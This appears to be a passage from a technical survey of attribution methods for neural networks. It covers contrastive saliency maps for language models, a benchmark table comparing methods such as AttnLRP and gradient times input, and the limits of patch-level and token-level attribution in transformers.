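A language model predicts the next word from tens of thousands of tokens, each of which is in effect a class. An ordinary saliency map for the predicted token mixes the evidence for its grammar with the evidence for its meaning. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) give the example of GPT-2 completing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary methods usually highlight "from", which explains the "-ing" ending but not why the word is "barking".

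A contrastive explanation asks why the model chose "barking" instead of another word, called the foil. With gradient times input, the score of token $i$ becomes

$$s_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial\,(S_{\text{barking}} - S_{\text{foil}})}{\partial x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the list of numbers that represents the token. With "crying" as the foil, the map highlights "dog", and with "walking" it highlights "stop". CLRP and SGLRP contrast the target with all the other classes at once, but here the user picks a single rival, and the choice determines which part of the decision the map explains.

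Yin and Neubig tested contrastive maps on sentences in which a grammatical rule identifies the word that should matter, such as the subject that makes a verb singular. For GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive maps generally agreed with the rule better than ordinary maps, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage was usually larger when the important word was further from the prediction.

In a user study, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. Their accuracy was 61.4% with no explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The difference between the two versions was small but statistically significant. When the model's answer was wrong, the students guessed its choice only 52.3% of the time even with contrastive maps, so the maps did little to help them anticipate errors.

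Arras and colleagues used the same kind of contrast to compare attribution methods. They used each method to explain the difference between the logits of a verb's singular and plural forms, and counted how often the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. One of the methods, ALTI-Logit, follows relevance through attention but not through the other main layers.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
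|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| LRP with constant attention | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Plain gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

No method ranked first on all three models, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. The plain gradient tied for first on BERT but performed close to random on Llama.

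Contrastive attribution is harder to use on real errors. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied AttnLRP to the difference between a wrong token's logit and that of a correct alternative. They used only pairs where substituting the alternative made the model recover from the error. Such pairs existed for 40.7% of the failures on a mathematics benchmark, but for only about 17% to 21% on three others, which covered instruction following, coding and agent tasks. The maps were informative for only some of these cases.

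Long answers raise another difficulty, because each word the model writes becomes an input for predicting the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that has written "Le chien est" and continues with "noir". Integrated Gradients assigns most of the credit for "noir" to the three preceding words, which is a fair account of the next-word prediction but explains little about how the user's prompt led to the answer. *DeltaTrace* (2026) addresses the prompt's role by explaining the log-probability of a whole stretch of text. It compares the original prompt with one in which selected tokens are masked, and divides the change in log-probability among those tokens.

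### What patches and word pieces can resolve

Rollout and the method from Chefer and colleagues give each patch one score. A 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches therefore gets a 14 by 14 grid, as coarse as Grad-CAM's on VGG-16. Chefer and colleagues enlarge the grid by bilinear interpolation, so the enlarged map still cannot show which part of a patch mattered. These methods would not get a tick for Input domain under the standard used for Grad-CAM in the 2020 table, where its cell is blank, even though the transformer takes patches as its tokens.

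A patch map can still be useful. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) explains the class "basenji", a breed of dog, for a photograph of a dog and a cat. The network answered "basenji" from only the top 2% of the patches, about four of 196, with the others replaced by neutral content. This is only one image, and the method optimises its scores for this kind of test.

Maps from deep layers need more caution in transformers than in convolutional networks. A cell in VGG-16's last convolutional layer can depend on only part of the image, but a patch token can depend on all of it after one layer of global attention. A high score on a deep token therefore doesn't establish that the evidence came from the patch at that position. Rollout is meant to trace this mixing back to the input, but it follows only the attention weights. AttnLRP and DAVE propagate scores back through the network and can produce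 maps at pixel resolution.

The smallest part of a text that a saliency method can score is a token. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, and methods such as AttnLRP can score every number in the list, but these numbers do not correspond to letters. Programs usually add these scores to get one score per token, so scores of +5 and −5 give a total of 0, the same as for a token that had no effect. If the model splits a word into several tokens, adding their scores to get one score for the word can hide opposing evidence in the same way.
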